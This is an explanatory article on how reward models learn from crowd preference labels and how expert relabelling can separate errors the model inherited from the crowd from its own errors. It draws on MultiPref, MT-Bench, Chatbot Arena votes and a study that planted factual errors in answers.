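# Expert relabelling of crowd preference data as a check on reward-model error

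## Crowd labels, reward models and what an expert's second judgement can show

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences. A person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Developers train a separate reward model on thousands of these pairs to score answers without a person, then use its scores to train the chatbot or select among its outputs. Most of the people who make the choices are crowd raters, who are paid workers or volunteers without specialist training in the subject of the answers. In expert relabelling, a specialist such as a physician, programmer or professional translator judges the same pairs to check how often an expert would have picked the other answer.

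An expert overturns a crowd label by picking the response the crowd did not choose. An overturned label does not always indicate a fault in the reward model, because the model may not have reproduced the crowd's mistake, and the expert is sometimes wrong.

### From a choice to a score

A reward model reads a prompt with one answer and returns a number. No rater ever supplies that number. Raters supply choices, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two by turning a difference between scores into a probability:

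P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and the difference between them is the margin. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the margin is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the chance that a rater prefers A is about 1/1.33, or 75%. A margin of zero gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

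In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model that already wrote summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. In the example above, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if the rater chose B. The larger penalty for B pushes B's score up and A's score down. The penalty is the same whether or not the rater was right. Where several people have judged the same pair, developers usually train on the majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice because it treats the dissenting votes as noise.

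### Why developers use crowd raters, and what their labels cannot reveal

Researchers use crowd raters mostly because they need many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, but they didn't have time to make all the comparisons they wanted, so they hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Specialists cost more and are scarcer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference pairs, treats expert annotation as an expense to avoid, and Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, calls it notoriously difficult to hire raters who can judge long answers. Gehrmann also argues that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only labels of the highest quality can improve them further.

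Developers normally test a reward model on pairs held out of training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. But the held-out labels come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), a paper on using language models as annotators, distinguishes how often a model matches the human reference label from how often it matches the truth. The held-out test conflates the two, although one can improve without the other. Suppose crowd raters pick the wrong answer on 15% of pairs, always because they prefer the longer reply. A reward model that has learned this preference perfectly scores 100% on held-out crowd labels, while a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 85%.

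Something similar happened in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Hired raters, working from the same instructions as in training, preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers themselves thought the quality of such summaries fairly low, but more labels from the same raters would only have confirmed the raters' preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that on a choice among four options, where guessing would give 25% agreement, researchers agreed with the raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, and with one another about 60% of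 the time.

### Four outcomes on a two-way choice

Once an expert has relabelled a pair of answers, the pair has three judgements, from the crowd, the reward model and the expert. A is the answer the expert prefers, and we assume for now that the expert is right. The crowd and the reward model can each prefer A or the other answer, so four combinations are possible.

| Crowd label | Reward model ranks higher | Expert label | Outcome |
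|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Correct ranking that matches the crowd |
| B | B | A | Inherited error |
| B | A | A | Crowd mistake that the model corrected |
| A | B | A | The model's own error |

The expert overturned the crowd label in both middle rows, but the reward model is wrong in only one of them. An overturned label is therefore evidence about the crowd, and becomes evidence about the reward model only once someone checks which answer the model ranked higher. Pairs that either the crowd or the expert called a tie fit none of the rows and need to be counted separately.

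In a hypothetical example, experts overturn the crowd label on 250 of 1,000 held-out pairs. On those 250, the reward model sides with the crowd 160 times and with the expert 90 times. On the other 750, it agrees with both groups 600 times and contradicts both 150 times. Its accuracy is 76% against crowd labels and 69% against expert labels. The usual test, which uses crowd labels, counts 160 errors the model inherited from the crowd as successes and 90 cases where it corrected the crowd as failures.

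Without an expert's judgement, we can't tell whether a reward model that disagrees with a crowd label has corrected the label or made an error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran an independent reward model over several public preference datasets and found a non-negligible number of pairs on which the model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The paper treats these pairs as potentially mislabelled. Some probably are, but errors by the reward model would produce the same disagreements.

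The comparison also depends on keeping training pairs separate from held-out ones. Training pushes the model towards the crowd label on every pair it sees, so it may agree with a wrong label there simply because it has memorised it. Agreement with a wrong label on a held-out pair suggests that the model has learned an error that generalises to new cases. Splitting the data at random by pair may not be enough, because several pairs can share a prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref, a public dataset labelled by both experts and crowd raters, has 10,461 pairs but only 5,323 distinct prompts, so a random split by pair would put some prompts in both sets.

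### Three ways to bring in the expert

In relabelling after the fact, experts judge a sample of pairs from a finished crowd-labelled dataset, preferably without seeing the earlier labels, which might sway them. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) proposed inviting further researchers to rate summaries that hired raters had rated in the early summarisation work, and measuring how often the researchers agreed with one another. The experts may work from different instructions or a different interface, and some of the overturns will then come from the change of conditions. The sample also has to be random for the overturn rate to describe the whole dataset.

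Parallel labelling avoids the change of conditions by giving the same pairs to both groups in one study. In MultiPref, two crowd raters and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain judged every pair. Measuring agreement within each group requires at least two raters per group and a dataset that keeps each person's label. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, considered four corpora for comparing groups of raters but had to drop two, one because it had a single participant per conversation and the other because only its aggregated scores had been published.

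Adjudication sends the expert only the cases on which earlier labels conflict. This is cheap, but it leaves any errors in the agreed cases uncorrected. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping rather than preference pairs, the first labels conflicted on 11.1% of cases. Expert review of these cases cut the estimated overall error from 9.5% to 2.1%. All of the remaining error was in the agreed cases, where an audit had found an error rate of 2.37%. The 2.1% estimate assumes that the one adjudicating expert was always right, which the study could not check.

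Medical statisticians have known the same design for decades as discrepancy analysis. Patients take two tests, and only those whose results conflict take a third. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on judging tests without a perfect reference and reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Some modified versions also retest a sample of the patients whose results agree.

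For reward models, the bias not only distorts the percentage but also hides inherited errors. Suppose that, in the invented example, experts see only the 240 pairs on which the crowd and the reward model disagree. They will find the 90 corrections and the 150 errors that are the model's own, but none of the 160 inherited errors, because the crowd and the model agree on those pairs by definition. A study of inherited error therefore has to show experts pairs on which the crowd and the model agree.

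### When the expert is wrong

Experts can disagree substantially with one another. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement of up to 25% between expert interpreters in some medical research and about 30% in the reading of satellite images. If one answer in a pair is better and two experts give the pair opposite labels, at least one of them is wrong. An overturn rate therefore mixes the crowd's errors with the experts' errors, and only measuring agreement between experts helps separate the two.

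A small calculation shows how. Assume that every pair has one better answer, that each expert picks the wrong one with the same probability e, and that everybody's errors are independent. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 20% of pairs, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.20 gives e ≈ 0.113, so each expert errs on about 11%. Now let c be the crowd's error rate. Crowd and expert disagree with probability c(1 − e) + e(1 − c). If that comes to 25%, then

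c = (0.25 − e)/(1 − 2e) ≈ 0.137/0.775 ≈ 0.18

The crowd errs on about 18% of pairs, although the expert overturns 25% of its labels. Of 250 overturns in 1,000 pairs, about 157 correct a crowd error and about 93, more than a third, are the expert's mistakes. Both are wrong on a further 20 pairs or so, which would count as upheld. Because the expert errs on about 11% of pairs in total, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would match a single expert of this kind only 89% of the time.

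In real data, the experts can have a higher estimated error rate than the crowd. Stiennon and colleagues found that hired raters agreed with researchers on 77% (±2) of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). (The researchers are experts here only because their judgement defined the task.) Under the formulas, these rates imply an error of about 16% for the researchers and 10% for the raters. This doesn't show that the raters understood the task better, because the margins of error overlap, the team had trained the raters and kept those who agreed with it, and it attributed much of the noise to hard and subjective comparisons. Still, anyone who saw only the 23% disagreement would have attributed all of it to the raters.

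The agreement rate has to be measured before the experts discuss the comparisons. In the same project it rose to about 95% on comparisons that the researchers had discussed, and 95% in the formula would imply an error rate under 3%. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built on long research reports, had three annotators with PhDs rank the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the benchmark excludes the cases that stayed unresolved. Discussion may well produce better labels, but agreement after discussion no longer measures how often one expert working alone is wrong.

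Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Some wrong answers fool nearly everyone, such as a fluent paragraph with an invented citation. If the crowd errs on a share c of pairs, the expert on a share e, and both on a share s, they disagree on c + e − 2s of the pairs, so the overturn rate misses the shared mistakes. With expert error at 11%, a 25% disagreement rate is consistent with a crowd error rate anywhere from 14%, if the two never err together, to 36%, if the crowd repeats every mistake the expert makes. Independent errors imply that s is about 2%, but if s is 6%, the crowd's error rate is 26%. Two experts are also likely to share mistakes, which makes the 11% too low. If both err together on 5% of pairs, a 20% disagreement between them implies that each errs on 15%.

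Medical researchers have tested corrections of this sort. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated a method by Staquet and colleagues, of which the calculation above is a symmetrical case. The method recovered a test's true accuracy when the errors of the test and the reference were independent, but failed when they were clearly correlated. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when its errors among the sick correlate with those of the reference.

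More elaborate models estimate the true labels and each rater's reliability together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces them to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method and to later versions that add the difficulty of each item. These models make better use of several raters per pair, but they still need an assumption about shared errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that in the medical literature, models with different assumptions about these errors have all fitted the data well but produced different accuracy estimates.

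Some pairs may not have a better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, where reasonable people differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* likewise reports pairs on which even trained annotators could not confidently name a winner. For such pairs, "error" is the wrong word in the calculation, and an expert's label records one more preference. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, but they could also choose a tie, so the two-way formula does not apply to that figure.

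### How unsure the reward model was

Expert labels can show that a reward model's ranking was wrong, and separate measures are meant to show whether that ranking was uncertain. The simplest is the margin between the two scores, since close scores mean a predicted preference near 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such measures, describes several others. Developers can train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and use the spread of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network over repeated passes. Bayesian methods, often using a shortcut called the Laplace approximation, estimate how far the model's parameters could move and still fit the training data. All three aim to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Other reward models output a variance with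 each score to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain however much data one collected. A small margin does not distinguish between the two, since it can come from too little data or from a pair on which raters split evenly. All these measures derive from the crowd labels, so a mistake that the crowd makes consistently may not register as uncertainty. Public benchmarks help little with this because, as Gehrmann points out, they report how often a reward model picks the right answer but not whether its scores are calibrated.

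## General chat: the MultiPref pairs judged by two crowd raters and two experts

The Allen Institute for AI released MultiPref in 2024. Its 10,461 pairs contain answers from six language models, mostly to open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. Two crowd raters and two experts labelled each pair, giving 41,844 labels in total. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the four raters worked independently and compared the answers overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They could prefer one answer, either clearly or slightly, or call a tie.

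An "expert" here only needed a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Zhang and colleagues report that the project recruited its raters on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, so both groups came from the same online workforce and differed in their qualifications. *ResponseRank* counts 227 raters, while Zhang and colleagues count 189. Expertise is also little help on many of the prompts. A physics degree helps a rater judge an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, but it's hard to think of a degree that would help with judging advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

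### Opposite winners on one pair in eleven

The dataset's creators assumed that raters within a group do not vary, and left testing this to later work. Jha found that they vary enough to complicate any comparison between the groups. When a group's two raters disagree, there is no majority, so an analyst who wants one label per group needs a rule for breaking ties.

Jha's main analysis avoids this by keeping only the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the dataset) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters agreed with each other. The experts' label differs from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs (about 265), which is the overturn rate. One group called a tie and the other picked a winner on 14.4% (about 415).

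A single pair shows how much a rule for splits can matter. Suppose that one expert prefers answer A, the other prefers B, and both crowd raters prefer B. Under a rule that ranks A above B above a tie, the experts' label becomes A, and the pair counts as an overturn. If the rule instead turns every split into a tie, the experts' label becomes a tie and the pair is no longer an overturn, although nobody has changed their mind. Jha tried several such rules on the dataset:

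| Treatment of a split between a group's two raters | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every pair with a split | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call the group's label a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Choose A first, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Choose B first, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose A first, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The 2.5% and the 9.2% count the same 265 or so overturned pairs, because only unanimous groups can name opposite winners when every split becomes a tie. The 2.5% divides those overturns by 10,461 pairs, and the 9.2% divides them by 2,885. The 29.8% comes from a rule that turns almost every split into a win for one response. When a group splits between A and B, the rule awards the pair to A. The labels in the dataset favour B by 1.78 to 1, so the other group has often chosen B, and the pair then counts as overturned.

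Jha calls 9.2% a floor because pairs on which each group agrees internally are probably easier than the rest. That is a reasonable guess about the pairs left out, but the 2.5% figure shows that 9.2% isn't a mathematical lower limit.

### How much of the difference is expertise

Some of these overturns would happen even if the experts were no better than the crowd. Suppose there are no ties and all four raters independently pick the worse answer 18% of the time. Two raters would then both pick the better answer on 67% of pairs and both pick the worse one on 3%. Both groups would be unanimous on about half of all pairs, and they would pick opposite winners on 8.8% of those, which is close to the 9.2% in MultiPref.

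This calculation shows that the overturn rate needs a comparison, though it doesn't rule out an effect of expertise, and real raters' mistakes are probably less regular than it assumes. One could pair each expert with a crowd rater and count how often the two mixed groups name opposite winners. If they disagreed on nearly 9% of unanimous pairs, the experts' degrees would explain very little of the overturn rate. Jha doesn't report this comparison.

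The experts' disagreement with each other, on 50.1% of pairs, supports the same conclusion. Jha doesn't name the scale behind this figure, but uses it to say how often a group needs a rule for splits, which implies three labels (A, B and tie) rather than the five-point scale the raters used. Two people choosing among these labels at random, in the proportions found in the dataset, would disagree roughly two-thirds of the time. Under every rule in the table, the experts' combined label differs from the crowd's on fewer pairs than the two experts disagree on. Combining two labels removes some noise, so the comparison isn't exact, but one expert's label is clearly a poor stand-in for the truth on these pairs.

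Jha also compares two groups of raters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers from six models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and counted them as experts for that reason. The benchmark's authors also judged some of the same answers, and Jha compares their labels with the recruits' labels, so this is not a comparison of a crowd with experts. On the 246 comparisons where neither group split, the labels differ on 30.5%, and the groups pick opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21 comparisons.

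Two groups that both count as skilled therefore contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd raters did. The questions and answers differ between the datasets, and with only 246 comparisons the 8.5% could easily be off by three points in either direction. Even so, the similar rates make it hard to attribute all of MultiPref's 9.2% to a difference in expertise.

In both datasets, much of the disagreement is about whether to call a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that two human raters agreed on 63% of first answers and 67% of follow-up answers when ties counted, and on 81% and 82% when only votes that named a winner counted. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, tabulates a small subset of the MT-Bench votes. The MT-Bench authors' label differed from the recruited experts' majority on 10 of 25 comparisons, but only two of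 the ten involved opposite winners. When Zheng and colleagues showed the recruited experts a judgement by the language model GPT-4 that contradicted their own, the experts were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

### Strong models, weak models and close answers

Experts and crowd raters disagreed about as often when the answers came from models of very different quality as when the models were closely matched. Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the answers and divided them into thirds. The groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third with the most closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the largest differences. These figures are much higher than 23.6% because they include pairs on which the two raters within a group disagreed, so they depend on the rule used to label those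 pairs.

The result is weaker evidence about close answers than it seems, because the gap is between two models' average quality over many prompts. A model that is better on average can still write the worse answer to a particular question, and two models of very different quality may give nearly the same answer to an easy one. Testing whether experts and crowd raters disagree on close calls would require measuring the gap in quality between the two answers in each pair.

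The six models were also fairly similar, with only about 20 percentage points of win rate between the best and the worst. MT-Bench covers a wider range, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and human raters on MT-Bench, ignoring ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Although they compared a machine with people rather than two groups of people, their result suggests that a larger gap between models might have produced a trend in MultiPref too.

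### Stable rankings and unstable labels

Developers also use preference labels to rank models. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by the experts' labels and then by the crowd's, and the order was identical. The rankings from the two groups in MT-Bench also matched. A model's rank depends on its average result over many comparisons, and reversed verdicts largely cancel out in an average. If switching from crowd to expert labels reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 results, adding 50 wins and removing 42, its win rate rises by less than one point. In MultiPref, the switch moved the models' win rates by at most 2.1 points in one direction and 2.8 in the other.

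Luck helped as well, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs and reranked the models, the two groups' rankings differed 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance that at least one would move is 86%, and with twenty it is practically certain. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that when a majority label depends on a single vote, removing that rater can flip the label, which can change the ranking if the models' scores are close enough.

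Even if crowd raters and experts rank the language models the same way, their labels could produce different reward models, because a reward model trains on each pair separately and not on labels averaged for each language model. Jha conjectures that this exposes reward models to the disagreement between the two groups, but did not train one to test it.

Whether the conjecture holds probably depends less on how many labels change than on whether the changes follow a pattern. Training also averages, in effect, across pairs that have something in common. Suppose that experts choose the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Reversing 9.2% of their labels at random would lower the 80% to about 74% and the margin to 1.07, so the more accurate answer would still score higher. But if the reversals were mostly on pairs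 where the less accurate answer was longer, the reward model could learn to reward length.

Two training studies on MultiPref offer indirect evidence that differences between raters carry useful information. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair. When training also used the level of agreement among the four raters, the average score on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose from 52.6% to 55.6%. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives less weight to unreliable raters, which improved chatbots trained directly on the preferences without a separate reward model. Neither study isolates the effect of expertise, which would require training two reward models on the same pairs, one with the experts' labels and one with the crowd's, and comparing their rankings on new answers.

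### AI judges agree more with the crowd

Jha tested one other use of individual labels, which is checking AI judges. Developers often ask a language model to judge pairs of answers, and they check it by counting how often it agrees with people. Jha gave three such judges a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and measured agreement on the pairs where the judge's verdict stayed the same. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the crowd on 53.8% of these pairs and with the experts on 46.9%, a difference of 6.9 points. The difference was 5.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.7 points for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

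All three differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the evidence is weaker on the estimate Jha had chosen in advance as the main one, which uses all the pairs. On that estimate the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the confidence interval includes zero for two of the judges. The order of the answers mattered much more than the choice of human group. When the answers were swapped, the first judge reversed its verdict on 44.6% of pairs and the other two on about 24%.

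Jha suggests that the judges may have absorbed crowd preferences from their training data, but had no access to that data and leaves the cause open. The lean towards the crowd is a reason for caution about using an AI judge instead of an expert to check crowd labels, because the judge may confirm some labels that an expert would overturn.

### Length, taste and factual mistakes

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five crowd raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those with only slight preferences. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 of these pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each, with moderate agreement. A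 pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
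| Factual errors, invented content or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These percentages don't measure how often raters made mistakes, because two raters may disagree when one misses an error or when both notice it but differ on how much it matters. Most of the other causes are matters of preference, which a degree in the subject can't settle.

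Zhang and colleagues pooled all the raters, so the table describes disagreements between any of them, including those between two experts. Disagreements occurred in 39% of MultiPref, or about 4,080 pairs, but the two experts jointly opposed the two crowd raters on only about 265, so few of the disagreements can have been clear splits between the groups. The causes could be quite different in those few, and factual errors might well be more common if experts are better at spotting them.

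In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted each rater's overall choice from the rater's own scores on separate criteria. They named a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. On 2,707 comparisons, the prediction contradicted the rater's choice 0.6% of the time. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores for the same pair, the rate rose to 28.8%. Using one other rater's scores raised the rate by a similar amount.

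The raters scored the answers differently on the criteria. They can't have disagreed merely because one cared more about truthfulness and another about helpfulness, since none of these predictions involved a trade-off between criteria. Some may have decided which answer they liked and then scored it higher on every criterion, which would also explain why their scores matched their choices so closely. MultiPref includes each rater's truthfulness rating and reasons for the choice, so researchers could count how often the crowd had missed a factual error in the 265 or so opposed pairs.

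## Factual accuracy: Chatbot Arena votes and answers with planted mistakes

Raters can only disagree about a factual error if at least one of them notices it, so the causes of disagreement in MultiPref can't show how many errors all four raters missed. Finding those errors requires looking up the facts or planting the errors, and researchers did both in 2023 and 2024. The language models they used are obsolete, and so their error rates are out of date. The results about human raters may have aged better, and one of the sources of votes has since become much more important.

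Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for one answer, call a tie or reject both. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The project is now a company called Arena, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used 155,577 of the votes to train reward models.

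### Graduate students check the votes

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, and one of two weaker models. They don't specify whether their random sample of 160 battles covers one pairing or both, but percentages such as 83.1% (133 of 160) fit 160 for each. The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who didn't know which model had written which answer. Their instructions were to check the facts carefully with outside resources such as a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison on average.

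| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and first expert agree | Voters and second expert agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The Chatbot Arena paper concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But agreement between voters and experts is easier to reach than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles, and the experts preferred it in 82.5% to 89.4% of cases. Leaving ties aside, labels that named GPT-4-Turbo the winner every time would have matched each expert more often than the real votes did.

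The voters also preferred GPT-4-Turbo, in 81.2% of battles against Llama and 76.3% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they ranked the models correctly. But the most informative pairs for training a reward model are the 11% to 18% on which an expert thought the weaker model did better, and the overall agreement rates are a poor measure of agreement on those pairs.

### How often the voters were wrong

The earlier correction for expert error gives an estimate for the Llama pairing. The two experts disagreed on 10.2% of battles, which implies that each erred on about 5.4%. An expert and the voters disagreed on 24.7%, taking the average of the two experts. The voters' error rate is then

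c = (0.247 − 0.054)/(1 − 0.108) ≈ 0.22

In 1,000 such battles, an expert would overturn 247 votes, rightly in about 205 cases and wrongly in about 42.

Chiang and colleagues put the gap between the two kinds of agreement at 5 to 10 points. They attribute it mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but they don't say how many disagreements involved a factual error. For the Llama pairing, the correction supports the view that the voters were usually at fault. The gap there is 14.5 points, which understates the voters' errors because it reflects only how much more often they err than experts do.

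The gap almost disappears in comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where voters agreed with an expert 78% of the time on average and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. The same formula gives error rates of 13% for the voters and 12% for the experts. The 5-to-10-point gap therefore doesn't describe either pairing well.

The voters did worse on the more lopsided pairing, which is odd because the better answer ought to be easier to spot there. Chance may explain part of this, since with 160 battles, each agreement rate could easily be off by five to seven points. The formula's assumption of independent errors may also fail. Each voter had written the prompt and knew what it was for, while the experts had to guess. If both experts misread a request in the same way, their shared mistake lowers the voter's estimated accuracy. The authors attribute most of the disagreement between experts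 to prompts with no single right answer.

### Surge AI's 52%

Surge AI gives a much harsher figure in a blog post, saying it analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, a voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has only a little over half the area. In the other, the winning answer put one of Dorothy's lines from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

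A commenter in the January 2026 Hacker News thread *LMArena is a cancer on AI* pointed out that Surge sells expert review of training data, which gives the company a commercial interest in the comparison. Surge doesn't disclose in its post how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether ties counted or how often two reviewers agreed with each other.

Without those details, the 52% is hard to interpret. If every battle had two possible outcomes and the reviewers were right more often than not, the voters would have to be wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with voters on only 17% to 27% of battles. Driss and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge their 155,577 battles, which excluded ties, and its verdicts differed from the voters' 32% of the time.

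Surge may have picked votes that already looked doubtful. It may also have counted ties. If so, 52% would be unremarkable, because MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other about as often.

Searches found no reply from Arena to Surge's post. Arena did answer a different critique, which accused it of letting favoured companies test unreleased models under an unstated policy. It replied that it had published the policy in March 2024. That dispute was about access to the leaderboard, not whether voters notice errors.

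### Difficult prompts from unverified experts

Arena also offers "expert" data, but the label refers to the prompts rather than the voters. In November 2025 it launched Arena Expert, which LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes as including only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's help page refers to prompts created by expert contributors. Driss and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena, describe the public dataset more exactly as a heavily filtered subset of ordinary Arena votes. The filter aims to find sophisticated, specialised prompts. About 5.5% of Arena's preference data carries the "expert" label.

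The filter therefore selects questions, and the label is still the vote of whoever asked. None of these descriptions mentions a check on the voter's qualifications. Someone who asks a hard question about protein folding may well be a biologist, but could also be a student who can't yet tell a good answer from a bad one. Scale Labs has come closer to identifying the voters on a rival platform. It took each user's latest job title from their résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. Knowing a voter's profession still doesn't make every vote an expert one, because an accountant who judges a medical answer is a lay rater.

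Driss and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs from science, mathematics and programming, with labels based either on the judgments of annotators with a relevant degree or software engineering experience, or on the known mathematical correctness of the solutions. A small reward model trained on the Arena votes had an average penalty of 0.663 on these pairs, calculated as in training. Giving each answer a 50% chance of being the better one would result in a penalty of 0.693, so by this measure the model was little better than guessing, although overconfidence can raise the penalty even when most of the rankings are right.

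The researchers then gave more weight in training to the votes that most improved the model's performance on a separate set of qualified pairs, and the penalty fell to 0.557. Some crowd votes are evidently much more useful than others for predicting what a qualified rater will prefer. But the votes that lost weight weren't necessarily wrong, since the method may partly have favoured votes on subjects similar to those in the separate set.

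### Planted errors and the appeal of length

Experts who check real answers can miss errors too. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting errors in the answers. They took 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each, in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct, three contained factual errors, and two imitated the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

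The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and the major ones were false statements and bad advice. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 crowd raters with strong records compared the answers in both orders. They made 5,280 comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each one. Twenty experts judged 200 of the same comparisons under the same instructions. The only requirement for experts was a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

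Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. All answers start at 1,000, and an answer rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time, with ties counting as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowd, long | Experts, long | Crowd, short | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1002 | 964 |
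| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 952 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 937 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 941 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 921 | 855 |

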